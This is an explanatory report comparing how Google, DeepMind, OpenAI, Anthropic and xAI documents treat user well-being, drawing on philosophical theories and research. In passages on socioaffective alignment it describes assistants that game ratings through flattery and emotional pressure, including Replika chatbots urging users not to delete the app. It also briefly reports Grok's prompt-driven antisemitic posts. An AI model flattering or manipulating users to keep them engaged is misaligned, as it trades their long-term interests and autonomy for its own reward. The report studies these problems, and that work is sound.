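# User well-being in the behaviour guidelines of Google, Meta, xAI and other AI developers

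## What these documents are and how they can imply a view of well-being

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on language models, programs that a developer trains first on large amounts of text and then on examples of how to answer people. Developers also write down how their models should act. They publish some of these texts and keep others for their own staff. In this report, *behaviour document* means any such text, of either kind.

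These documents mostly cover accuracy, tone, the law and forbidden subjects. Companies differ a good deal in how much they write about what is good for the user. Google's public guidelines for Gemini, Meta's leaked content standards, and the instructions that xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) publishes for Grok contain little or nothing on the subject. However, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave it a full chapter in a 2024 paper. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both address it in the rules for their models.

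These documents are hard to compare. Companies write them for different readers, so an omission from one kind of document means less than the same omission from another. A rule can also imply a view of what is good for people without mentioning well-being.

### The kinds of document

A company's scientists, often with university co-authors, write research papers mainly for other researchers. A paper has room for a long argument about what benefits people, but it has no effect on a model unless a product team adopts the argument.

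Policy and safety staff write public guidelines for users, customers, journalists and regulators. Some of these are a page or two of principles with no stated link to training, while others are long and used in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as crucial to how Anthropic trains its models and names Claude as its primary audience. A user, Richard Weiss, found outside evidence of the link to training late in 2025, when he got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values that was not in the instructions the model receives at each use. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic confirmed the text came from training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI is still working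 on methods to train the Spec's values into its models, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that the models do not yet fully reflect the text.

Internal standards are for the employees and contractors who train and rate models. Raters score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well, so one line in a rater's handbook can change the model's behaviour more directly than a public promise does. Outsiders normally see these standards only when somebody leaks them.

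A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages each time the model is used. It is written by the developer's product staff or by a business that has built its own service on the model, and often the user cannot see it. It does not alter the trained model, so it can be changed quickly. In July 2025, when Grok 4 began to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI responded by changing a few lines of the prompt. Prompts can also create new features. OpenAI built ChatGPT's "study mode", a tutoring feature, with little more than custom instructions.

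Usage policies are different again, because they bind people. Lawyers write them, and users or business customers accept them as a condition of service. Anthropic's business customers, for example, take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their own platforms when they accept its policies. Such a policy may also affect the model indirectly, since Anthropic lets those customers change Claude's default behaviour only within the policy's limits. But usage policies are contracts about what customers may do, so they are unlikely to contain a theory of well-being.

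### Who publishes system prompts

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed eight developers. It found that Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

Both positive entries need qualifying. Anthropic has published the prompts for its web and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. xAI began posting Grok's prompts in a public code repository after two incidents in which, according to the company, someone changed a prompt without authorisation. At the time of the survey, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on the web and on the social network X, and for some smaller features.

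Willison, who has followed system prompts closely for years, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products. That contradicts the survey's account of xAI. He may have been thinking of the gaps in xAI's record. In July 2025 the company blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok on prompt text that had never appeared in the repository, which staff were updating by hand. A published Grok prompt is therefore good evidence of what xAI was willing to show, but somewhat weaker evidence of the prompt Grok was using.

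Developers are more open about their programming tools. OpenAI and the French company Mistral both release the prompts of their coding agents, though a user's life outside the code is rarely relevant to those prompts.

### Three theories of well-being

In everyday speech, well-being is mostly about health. Philosophers use the word more broadly to mean what is good for a person in itself, rather than just useful as a means. Money is useful in this sense, for example, while friendship is, on many views, part of what makes a life go well.

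The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard division of theories of well-being into three kinds. According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over suffering. According to desire theory, it is getting what one wants. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they feel about them.

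Suppose a woman with a free Saturday evening asks a chatbot how to spend it. She could watch a comedy series, which she would enjoy most. She could finish cataloguing her late father's stamps, which bores her but which she wants done more than anything else. Or she could visit an old friend whom she has little wish to see and no longer enjoys being with. A hedonist would recommend the comedy, and a desire theorist would recommend the stamps. Someone who puts friendship near the top of an objective list of goods would recommend the visit. A chatbot that recommends one of the three is in effect favouring one of these views. Telling her to decide for herself is not quite neutral either, since it treats her own choice as what matters.

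Each theory faces a well-known objection, and the Google DeepMind chapter adds objections of its own. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly on this ground. The usual objection to objective lists is that they are elitist, because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if that person also enjoys or wants it.

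### What people choose and what they would choose

Desire theory has difficulty saying which desires count, and this problem is the one most relevant to software. Economists took up the theory partly because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. A person's *revealed preference* is what their behaviour shows they want. If the woman with the stamps has watched comedies for the past eight Saturdays, her revealed preference is for comedies, whatever she tells the chatbot. Her *ideal preference* is what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. For example, the friend may be about to move abroad, and she would go at once if she knew.

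Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary drug shows a problem with measuring well-being by counting satisfied desires. The drug is free, always available and highly addictive. It gives no pleasure, but the addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for it and suffers badly without it. Taking it adds a satisfied desire to the count every day for life, but hardly anyone would conclude that the addict's life is going better. A developer that judges users' satisfaction by how often they come back faces the same problem, because a product can create the desire that it then satisfies.

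People can also choose badly because they do not know their other options. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay there without knowing what it would be like to work as a cook or a gardener elsewhere. Ideal preferences deal with both cases but raise another problem. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants, above everything, to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A defender of ideal preferences has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

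On a strict desire theory, a person benefits only from getting something they actually want. Giving them what they *would* want with better information, while they still do not want it, is in effect acting on an objective list. A chatbot following the strict theory could tell the woman that her friend is leaving, but nudging her toward the visit without telling her why would be paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good.

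### How a rule can presuppose a theory

Developers rarely name a theory of well-being, but their rules may make sense only on some view of what is good for users. That unstated view is the developer's *working theory of well-being*. "Do what the user asks" fits a desire theory that takes requests at face value. "Protect the user's health" implies that health belongs on a list of things that are good for users, because the rule applies even to users who don't care about their health and enjoy ruining it.

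Such inferences are easy to overdo. Health is useful on every theory of well-being. A hedonist values it because illness hurts, and a desire theorist values it because sick people get less of what they want. The encyclopedia distinguishes which things make up well-being from why they are good for people, and a rule about health bears at most on the first question. The study mode prompt, which Willison extracted from ChatGPT, forbids the model to do the user's homework and has it lead the user to the answer with questions and hints. This rule fits an objective list theory that includes knowledge. It fits a desire theory equally well, because the student chose to switch study mode on, provided that the student's desire to learn is stronger than the desire to finish quickly.

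A rule may also have nothing to do with the user's good. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives three general aims, one of which is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A rule to refer distressed users to a professional could serve that aim as easily as it serves the users. Askell and colleagues fear that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, the model would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

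A theory of well-being also doesn't settle how far to interfere in people's lives. Someone can believe that friendship is good for everyone and still think that nobody, including a chatbot, should push people into it. A company that tells its model to respect users' choices may think that people are the best judges of their own good, that autonomy is part of that good, or that the matter is not the company's concern.

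### Three levels of wording

It is easier to establish what a document contains than what its writers believed, and three levels are enough to classify the wording. At the lowest level, the developer does not mention the user's good. At the middle level, the developer protects users from named harms, such as encouragement to self-harm. A document that goes no further is a *harm list*, which names forbidden outputs but contains little about what to promote. At the highest level, the developer asks the model to promote the user's long-term good.

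Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with a job application and mentions in passing that he has talked to it until four in the morning every night this week. Under rules of the lowest kind, the model would only help with the application. A harm list usually leads to the same result, because nothing forbidden has happened. Only guidelines at the highest level give the model a reason to pay attention to the late nights and possibly bring them up.

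In this report, a document is "thin" on well-being if it stays at the lower two levels. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's current Model Spec are useful comparisons because both go further, in different ways. The levels do not rank companies, because a model instructed to promote well-being can end up nagging users, and an omission from a document is weak evidence of how a company trains its models or what its staff care about.

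Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, on 21 January 2026. The constitution includes wellbeing among the things Claude must attend to in order to be helpful, and asks Claude to weigh "the long-term flourishing of the user" alongside immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster engagement or reliance that does not serve the person. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of ideal preferences. Elsewhere the wording is closer to hedonism (people should come away feeling better off) or to an objective list (honesty, genuine connection and personal growth are signs of real care), so no single theory covers all of it. The constitution also rules out paternalism and lists respect for the user's autonomy as a separate item.

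OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values behind its Model Spec of 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency comes closest to a view of the user's good. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on ideal preferences. The model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, but it must not treat its own prediction of the user's second thoughts as the user's decision. OpenAI therefore wants the model to help users choose well while leaving the choice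 to them. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI downgraded a section headed "love humanity" when it cut back what it called style guidance.

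## Google DeepMind's 2024 chapter on well-being

Google's fullest discussion of what is good for users is in a research paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), rather than in its rules for Gemini. Ten of its more than 200 pages cover the subject. The paper has 57 authors, most of them from Google DeepMind or Google Research and the rest mainly from universities. Eight Google employees wrote the well-being chapter, with Nenad Tomašev as first author. They include Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, who led the whole paper.

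"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" is meant to inform the people who build and test assistants, guide policy, support academic research and contribute to public debate. Its well-being chapter ends with mildly worded recommendations that developers "may want to consider". Google cites the paper on its product page for Gemini, but no product team is required to follow it.

The authors define an advanced AI assistant as a system that a person talks to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out series of actions on that person's behalf. They date the first ones to the second half of 2023, so they had few studies to draw on. They call their method speculative and admit that experts wrote the paper with little direct input from users, so it may have blind spots.

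### Objections to the three theories

Gabriel and colleagues begin with hedonism, desire theory and objective list theories, and report objections to each. They repeat Nozick's objection to hedonism, that people value more than pleasure. Critics also object that hedonism treats all pleasures alike, so enjoying someone else's pain adds as much to a person's well-being as enjoying a concert. They also see no obvious way to compare the quality of different people's experiences. Gabriel and colleagues reply that this last problem affects hedonism's usefulness in economics and public policy more than its plausibility as a theory. That is fair as philosophy, but a company that trains an assistant for millions of people is in much the same position as a policymaker, because it has to compare its users somehow, or at least average over them.

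The objection to desire theory is that people often come to enjoy things they had never thought of wanting. A man whose neighbour drags him to choir practice may find that singing becomes the best part of his week. An assistant that worked only from his existing wishes would never have suggested it. A desire theorist can answer that he would have wanted to sing if he had known what it was like. But that answer replaces his actual preferences with ideal ones, which an assistant can only guess at.

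Objective lists raise a problem of authority, because someone has to decide what goes on the list and whether it is permissible to disregard the wishes of people who disagree with it. No one has to follow a philosopher's list, but if a company trained its own list into a popular assistant, it would affect people who had never seen the list and had no say in it.

### Psychology and measurement

The chapter adopts none of the three theories and instead draws on self-determination theory from psychology, which identifies autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with other people) as needs whose neglect may damage well-being. It also cites studies that link well-being to creative work and to reaching one's goals. These findings don't settle the philosophical dispute, since a hedonist can accept them all and argue that competence and company improve well-being because they feel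 good. But the findings give a developer something more definite to look for than satisfied customers. For example, a man who finds writing hard might have an AI assistant draft all his emails. He gets what he asks for every time, but his competence doesn't grow and may shrink.

Much of what affects well-being, such as the economy and the environment, is outside an individual's control, and culture shapes what people count as a good life. The chapter concludes that developers who aim to improve well-being must be open about what they assume it is.

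To train an assistant to support well-being, developers also need a way to measure it. Subjective measures ask people how happy or satisfied they are, usually by questionnaire. Objective measures use observable indicators such as education, household income and spending. Both make it difficult to compare groups. Two people in different countries may each rate their lives at seven out of ten and mean different things, and spending matters more to some groups than to others. An assistant that learned from one population's answers could therefore serve another population badly.

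Every measure also implies a view of what well-being is. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed the U-index, which measures the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. They reasoned that most practical interventions aim to reduce suffering, not to maximise happiness. Critics answer that such measures leave out eudaimonic well-being, which includes meaning, personal growth and the realisation of one's abilities. A woman who is never miserable but never does anything she cares about would have a perfect score on the U-index. A developer that adopted the index as its target would in practice be adopting only the part of hedonism concerned with avoiding suffering, whatever view of well-being it stated publicly.

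Most of what the theories describe cannot be observed directly. No instrument measures pleasure, for example, so researchers rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to rise and fall with it. A proxy has high construct validity if it relates closely to what it stands for. Convenient proxies often have low validity. Income is fairly easy to record, but a higher income often doesn't make people more satisfied with their lives.

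In a footnote, Gabriel and colleagues point out that illness is a weaker proxy for well-being late in life than one might expect, given how many other good things health makes possible. In a 2017 study by Gerlach and others, morbidity (how much illness people had) accounted for only 20% of the variance in reported well-being. An assistant that judged elderly users' lives by their medical records would often be wrong about who was doing badly. The figure does not mean that illness matters little to the people who have it. Reported well-being is also a proxy, so some of the unexplained 80% may be noise in people's answers.

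Even a valid proxy for well-being can mislead a developer who acts on it. Most measures of well-being rest on correlations, and a correlation in old data can disappear once somebody intervenes. Suppose a company finds that people who chat with its assistant after midnight report lower well-being, and closes the service at midnight. This helps users if the late chats caused their low mood, but if insomnia caused both, they still can't sleep and have lost a source of comfort. The chapter concludes that records of past use may not be enough and that developers need to test changes experimentally and observe the outcome.

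Measuring well-being accurately also reduces users' privacy. The chapter considers data from phones and wearable devices, signals in conversation, and users' own reports of how happy they are. An assistant that uses many such sources is less likely to treat one proxy as the whole of a person's well-being, but it also holds a great deal of information about that person. The chapter still recommends starting with a rich set of proxies and revising it with the public's help. It also recommends that developers monitor the results, in case the assistant's scores on the proxies improve without any benefit to the user.

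### Why satisfying preferences is not enough

Developers already train assistants on human preferences by having raters score a model's answers. Gabriel and colleagues accept this, but they object to making preference satisfaction the whole aim. They still want assistants to respect what users say they want, and they regard autonomy as a possible part of well-being.

The argument is that an assistant can observe users' revealed preferences through their requests, clicks, ratings and return visits, but has no direct access to their ideal preferences. Where the two differ, an assistant that optimises for what it observes may satisfy immediate wishes at the expense of long-term well-being. Commercial incentives make this more likely, because a company can earn more from a product that people like and keep using than from one that benefits them in ways they may not notice.

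The supporting evidence came from older technology. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, tend to optimise for an immediate response because that is the signal they get. Apps also compete for attention, so a company that encourages restraint may lose its users' time to a rival. The authors acknowledge that short-term and long-term interests can coincide. Some of the studies they cite on technology in general link heavy screen use to loneliness, while others find promise in digital health tools. There was little research on assistants themselves in April 2024, so this part of the case was a prediction by analogy.

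Preferences have other defects as a guide to well-being. They can contradict one another, and some users have no strong preferences or cannot put them into words. What people say they want can also conflict with what they do. For example, a user may tell her assistant that she wants to learn Spanish, then ask it for a translation whenever she needs a sentence. The authors suspect that an assistant built on desire theory would be easier to steer toward spurious goals than one built on an objective list. They come no closer than this to favouring a theory, and they offer little argument for it.

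One partial solution is for the assistant to offer several plans that balance the user's goals differently and let the user choose. The woman with the free Saturday evening could see what the comedy, the stamps and the visit would each give her and what she would miss. This leaves the decision with her and may tell her something she did not know. But the assistant still selects which plans to show, and the chapter describes the technical problem of generating plans that are both good and varied as then unsolved. It calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants.

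### When assistants change what people want

The argument so far takes a user's preferences as given, but months of use may change them. That makes it hard to tell whether an assistant has improved the user's life or the user has merely adapted to the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate this with a 2008 study in which Smith and Kantor compared a search system with versions they had deliberately made worse. People succeeded just as often with the worse versions because they changed how they searched, so the difference in quality couldn't be seen from the success rate alone.

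Users' adaptation to an assistant could go deeper than search habits. A model that learns from approval may learn to flatter, and a user who grows used to flattery may give it even higher ratings. This would count as progress on a measure of satisfaction. The result resembles the effect of Parfit's imaginary drug, which creates the desire it satisfies. This effect can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

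Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) built a research agenda around this worry in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Gabriel was the only author from DeepMind; Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author, worked at Oxford and the UK AI Safety Institute. Kirk and her colleagues argue that alignment research has usually assumed that people's goals are stable and formed before they use the system. A long relationship with an assistant can change what a person wants and how they judge its answers, so developers are trying to align the assistant with goals that can change as people use it.

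"Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" uses the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI system uses social and emotional cues to gain short-term rewards, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, to the detriment of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The system might flatter users or put emotional pressure on them not to leave. Chatbots on the companion app Replika, for instance, have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

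Kirk and colleagues connect the problem to the needs in self-determination theory. On competence, they ask whether an assistant should please the user now or cause some discomfort for the sake of later growth. On autonomy, they ask how a person's choices can remain their own when the assistant helps to shape them. On relatedness, they ask how artificial companionship can exist beside human friendship without weakening it. They leave these questions open but suggest adding friction in places, such as a small barrier before the assistant takes over a task, so that the user's own abilities do not decline. Friction that the user has not agreed to would be a mild form of paternalism. Kirk and colleagues also point out that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which cannot show how a relationship changes someone over months.

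### The six recommendations

The 2024 chapter closes with six recommendations to developers:

1. Give experts in psychology, health and the social sciences a larger role in design, and involve people from different demographic and cultural groups.
2. Be clear and open about which conception of well-being informs the design, and adapt it to context instead of imposing a universal one.
3. Choose suitable proxies with the help of research on measurement, and do not assume that higher productivity makes people better off.
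4. Distinguish short-term from long-term preferences and revealed from ideal ones, ask users about their goals, and avoid giving too much weight to immediate satisfaction.
5. Collect data on well-being in ways that are effective and ethical, which includes testing whether the proxies work and protecting privacy.
6. Monitor what assistants do to people after release, using explicit metrics that experts and technical teams develop together.

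The other recommendations depend heavily on the second. A developer can't tell whether a proxy for well-being is any good, or decide which preferences to discount, without knowing what well-being is. The second also takes the least work to follow, because a company could comply by publishing a paragraph. It is the easiest for outsiders to check too, since they only have to read what the company has written. To check most of the others, they would need access to staff, data or internal tests.

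Under the recommendation, a developer has to be definite about its conception of well-being and also let that conception vary between cultures and uses, and these aims are in tension. A developer could technically comply by saying "It depends on the user", but that would tell the user almost nothing. It would be more useful to specify what depends on the user and what does not. For instance, a company might let users define their own goals but have its assistant discourage self-starvation regardless of those goals. Gabriel and colleagues don't give an example of such a statement or say which conception Google's own assistants should follow.

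### Users' interests and competing claims

Well-being is only one of the things an assistant might serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six possible targets for AI: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He favoured principles that combine them and that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Gabriel and Keeling returned to this list in the 2024 paper's chapter on value alignment and treated the user's good as one claim among several.

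Gabriel and Keeling consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. It might favour the developer over the user by keeping people engaged or dependent for profit, or favour society over the user by restricting personal freedom too much for a collective goal. Some failures benefit nobody, such as when long reliance on an assistant erodes a person's skills. They expect misalignment unless developers work against it, partly because of the same commercial incentives that the well-being chapter warns about.

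They also criticise an influential formula, set out by Amanda Askell and other Anthropic researchers in 2021, that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. They grant that it has worked well in practice, but object that it rests on people's interests, which nobody has defined. If a person's good has several parts, such as health, education and happiness, these can conflict, and the formula offers no way to choose between them. Gabriel (2025) went further in an Oxford talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, calling the formula incomplete and its justification "of the wrong kind". PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page lists an article of the same title among Keeling's publications, in the journal *Philosophical Studies* that year. Its subtitle, "AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims", suggests that the alternative is fairness between the people an assistant affects.

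In the 2024 paper, Gabriel and Keeling also tentatively define an assistant as aligned with a single user when it benefits that user at their request and in the way they expect. They intend this to protect autonomy, because they fear that people who depend on well-meaning assistants may lose control of their own lives.

The definition is in tension with the well-being chapter. The man who mentions during a job application that he has been up until four every night has not asked for help with his sleep, so an assistant that followed the definition strictly would not bring it up. It would also never introduce anyone to choral singing, because users do not expect the benefits of a surprise. Users could reduce the conflict by telling an assistant at the start that they want it to speak up about such things, since its remarks would then be something they had requested.

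### Dependence on assistants

In the chapter on relationships, Manzini, Gabriel and four others limit themselves to identifying what makes a relationship with an assistant inappropriate, and they leave people free to choose among the rest. They judge relationships by benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, which they take from ethical writing about relationships between people.

Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants may hinder users' flourishing by being too easy to get along with. One Replika user liked not having to deal with a partner's family, children and friends. An assistant that always agrees gives people no reason to question their own assumptions, and they may come to expect the same compliance from other people. Gabriel and colleagues raise the possibility of notifying adults after prolonged use and letting parents set time limits for children, but they treat both as design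 questions for further research.

The chapter describes users as emotionally dependent when they find it very hard or impossible to part with the technology. This differs from a harmless attachment, such as a child's to a toy. The chapter treats manipulation as the main danger, because a person who cannot leave is easier to push into beliefs or choices they would otherwise reject. Dependence between two people can be lopsided too, but an assistant has no feelings, so anger or disappointment give the user no leverage over it.

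The authors recommend that developers not deliberately design assistants to encourage emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant tell users that it missed them. They want this rule to be strictest for children and lonely people. Because dependence can also arise unintentionally, they suggest that developers test for it and learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They also doubt that accepting the terms of service once is adequate consent to a relationship that may change what a person values.

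People can also depend on an assistant for practical reasons. The authors imagine a visually impaired user who relies on an assistant to get around the city and so does not register for a healthcare programme that offers the same help. If the company later drops the product, the user has neither the assistant nor a place in the programme. The authors argue that a developer whose product meets such needs takes on something like a professional's duty of care, and should at least reduce the harm if it ends the service. In early 2023 the company behind Replika removed some features of its companions, and distressed users compared the change to losing a best friend. The authors' evidence on attachment came largely from press reports about individual users, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how common it is.

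Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini returned to these values with James Evans of the University of Chicago in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*. They wrote that agents need to align with users' well-being as well as users' and developers' intentions, and should complement human relationships rather than replace them. They also called for long-term studies of extended use, including randomised controlled trials. Such trials could supply the causal evidence that the well-being chapter identified as missing.

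In a forthcoming article with Benjamin Lange and Amanda McCroskery, listed on PhilPeople, Keeling and Manzini also propose that an agent's engagement should depend on the user behaving appropriately. An agent could distance itself from a user who behaves badly, or disengage altogether. The aim is to protect the interests of both users and society. However, sudden coldness hurt Replika's users, so this response could also harm someone who is already dependent on an agent.

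### Whether assistants should do more than avoid harm

Early in the chapter, Gabriel and colleagues state that assistants should not harm users' well-being. They "remain agnostic" on whether developers should also aim to raise it above a baseline in all cases.

The chapter leaves open whether every assistant should have improving well-being as its overall aim. But it later describes untapped potential in assistants that improve physical and mental well-being, and expresses hope for systems that show something like care for people's growth. On the three levels of wording, its position lies between the middle and the highest. It protects well-being in general, which goes further than a list of forbidden outputs, but it doesn't require developers to promote well-being.

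Even the modest half of the position, avoiding harm, requires a theory of well-being. Whether an assistant harms a man who stays up late talking to it depends on what is good for him. If the conversations are the happiest part of his day, a hedonist might call them a benefit until the lack of sleep makes him feel worse. Someone who holds an objective-list theory that includes friendship might see harm from the first week. A developer that only wants to avoid harm therefore has as much reason to state its conception of well-being as one that wants to do good.

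Some of the same people later took a position in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI should remain safe and also actively support human flourishing. Four of its sixteen authors, including Tomašev, had worked on the 2024 paper. Seven were at Google DeepMind, but others came from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper cannot be read as Google's policy.

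The chapter compares today's safety work to psychology in the period when it studied mainly illness. It argues that rules against harm set only a minimum, and that an assistant can obey all of them while slowly weakening a person's judgement or independence. Such rules also become harder to write as assistants take on more varied tasks, because nobody can list every harm in advance. A positive aim might cover the cases that the rules miss and prevent faults, such as flattery, that developers now correct one at a time. This is still a hypothesis. Its support comes from psychology, where programmes that build on people's strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms, and that result may not carry over to training a language model.

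Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family of theories, perfectionism, on which a good life consists in exercising human capacities well. They do not choose between the four, because they think the goods support one another. For example, virtues help people to reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. This is plausible over a lifetime, but it is less helpful when someone has to choose between the comedy, the stamps and the friend on a particular Saturday evening. They accept that such trade-offs exist but do not rank the goods, so on this point they are no more definite than the 2024 chapter.

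The authors are more definite about who should decide. Users could choose an assistant that follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term goals. The authors call the second arrangement consented guidance and contrast it with a company imposing its own goals. It extends the earlier idea that an assistant should benefit people who ask for it, since the user asks once, in advance, for help that may be unwelcome later. They also propose training models to resist short-term wishes that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. They raise, but do not answer, the question of when an assistant may resist a user who has stated no such goals or has changed their mind.

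The chapter calls for long-term studies to measure whether an assistant helps a person grow or makes them dependent on it. Because such studies are slow, it suggests watching for early changes in autonomy, competence and relatedness. One sign of success would be that a user finishes a task with help and can later do it alone. These early signs would be proxies, and developers would have to show that they predict how people fare years later.

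Laukkonen and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which they regard as already rich in positive aims. They want future versions to specify which dimensions of well-being a model should support and how it should balance rival ideas of a good life. This is close to the 2024 chapter's second recommendation, but applies to particular companies' rules. One of their examples from the Model Spec was the instruction to "love humanity", which OpenAI downgraded five months later.

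## Google's public rules for Gemini

In July 2024, three months after *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* appeared, Google published two short pages of rules for Gemini. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists what Gemini should not produce. *Our approach to the Gemini app* covers how it should handle requests and gives a few worked examples. Neither page contains the word "well-being". Google does not state on either page what it thinks is good for users, although its own researchers had just recommended that developers do so.

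Google trains Gemini to follow the guidelines, and it presents the worked examples as responses it is training Gemini to give. An omission from either page therefore means more than an omission from a press release would. But the pages are brief public summaries, and Google may give its staff and raters longer instructions.

Google published both pages on 25 July, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), after a run of embarrassing answers. Its AI summaries had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and the company blamed very rare or malicious queries. The approach page still uses "how many rocks should I eat a day?" as an example of a question that models get wrong because serious answers rarely appear in their training data. This background may partly explain why the rules deal with single bad answers and not with how months of use affect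 a person.

Google has changed little since. In May 2026 the guidelines' stated aim was the same one Axios quoted in 2024. By August 2026 the approach page had lost at least one example from 2024, in which Gemini was supposed to decline to say whom to vote for in the next US presidential election and refer the user to Google's search engine. Google still called the April 2024 ethics paper "recent" on that page. Anthropic had meanwhile published a constitution with passages on users' long-term flourishing, and Google had added nothing similar.

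### Six kinds of forbidden output

Google's stated goal is for Gemini to be "maximally helpful" without producing anything that might offend people or cause real-world harm. Google doesn't define help, and nearly all the detail in its rules is about harm and offence. Google "aspires" to have Gemini avoid six kinds of output.

| Forbidden output | Examples from the guidelines | Who mainly benefits from the rule |
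|---|---|---|
| Threats to child safety | Sexual abuse material and other content that exploits children | Children |
| Dangerous activities | Instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; help with buying illegal drugs or building weapons | The user and other people |
| Violence and gore | Excessive blood or injuries, gratuitous violence against animals | People who would find it offensive or upsetting |
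| Harmful factual inaccuracies | Medical claims that conflict with the scientific consensus, false disaster alerts | The user and anyone else who acts on the answer |
| Harassment, incitement and discrimination | Calls to attack someone, statements that dehumanise a group | The people under attack |
| Sexually explicit material | Pornography, depictions of sexual assault | People who would find it offensive or upsetting |

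Only the rules on dangerous activities and on inaccuracies directly protect the user's own interests. The first covers suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and Google makes no exception for users who want instructions for these. The second lists health, safety and finances. Health, safety and money are useful under every theory of well-being, so the list reveals little about what Google thinks a good life consists of.

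The protection is also narrow, because the rule on finances applies only to false statements. Suppose a man asks Gemini how to borrow against his house to bet on the football season. An answer with the wrong interest rate could break the rule, but an accurate explanation of the loan would not, even though it may do him more harm.

Each rule also describes a kind of output that Gemini should not generate. This suits a company that has to check answers in bulk, because a rater can compare each answer with the list and decide whether it passes. Emotional dependence is hard to catch this way because it can develop over many messages that are each harmless. A rater who looked at a single friendly bedtime message would find nothing wrong. A list of forbidden outputs can therefore miss the harm even if the developer cares a great deal about preventing it.

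Google takes context into account, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. It also warns that Gemini will sometimes break the rules, because a language model produces a different response each time. Google expects users to act responsibly and obey its Prohibited Use Policy. It promises to update the guidelines as it learns how people use the app and "find it most helpful".

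### What "serve you well" means

Google begins the approach page by saying that Gemini's "top priority is to serve you well". It puts this under the heading "Follow your directions", and goes on to describe Gemini as a "steerable tool" that follows the user's instructions as well as it can within specific limits. In this context, serving people well mostly means doing what they ask. Read alone, the sentence would be compatible with any theory of well-being, including one on which a doctor serves a patient well by refusing to prescribe antibiotics for a cold.

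Under the next heading, "Adapt to your needs", Google describes needs for different kinds of answer: imaginative writing for a poem, authoritative sources for a factual question, and several points of view on a divisive topic. By the end of the passage, Google treats users' expectations as the same thing as their needs, though the two often differ. For example, a man who has been up until four every night needs sleep, but he expects Gemini to help with his job application.

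Under "Safeguard your experience", Google describes its limits on Gemini as "narrow". Its examples of restricted content are pornography, very gory images and instructions for self-harm. Google wants Gemini to explain its refusals and to refuse less often over time, and it is exploring filters that users could adjust to get a broader range of responses. It sets no matching goal for Gemini to notice more often when a request is bad for the person making it.

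Much of the page seems to address a different worry, that Gemini might push political or moral opinions on people. Gemini should convey no particular beliefs unless the user tells it to. It should focus on the request, without making assumptions about users' intentions or judging their point of view. These rules would not strictly forbid a remark about the applicant's late nights, but they provide no grounds for one and somewhat discourage it.

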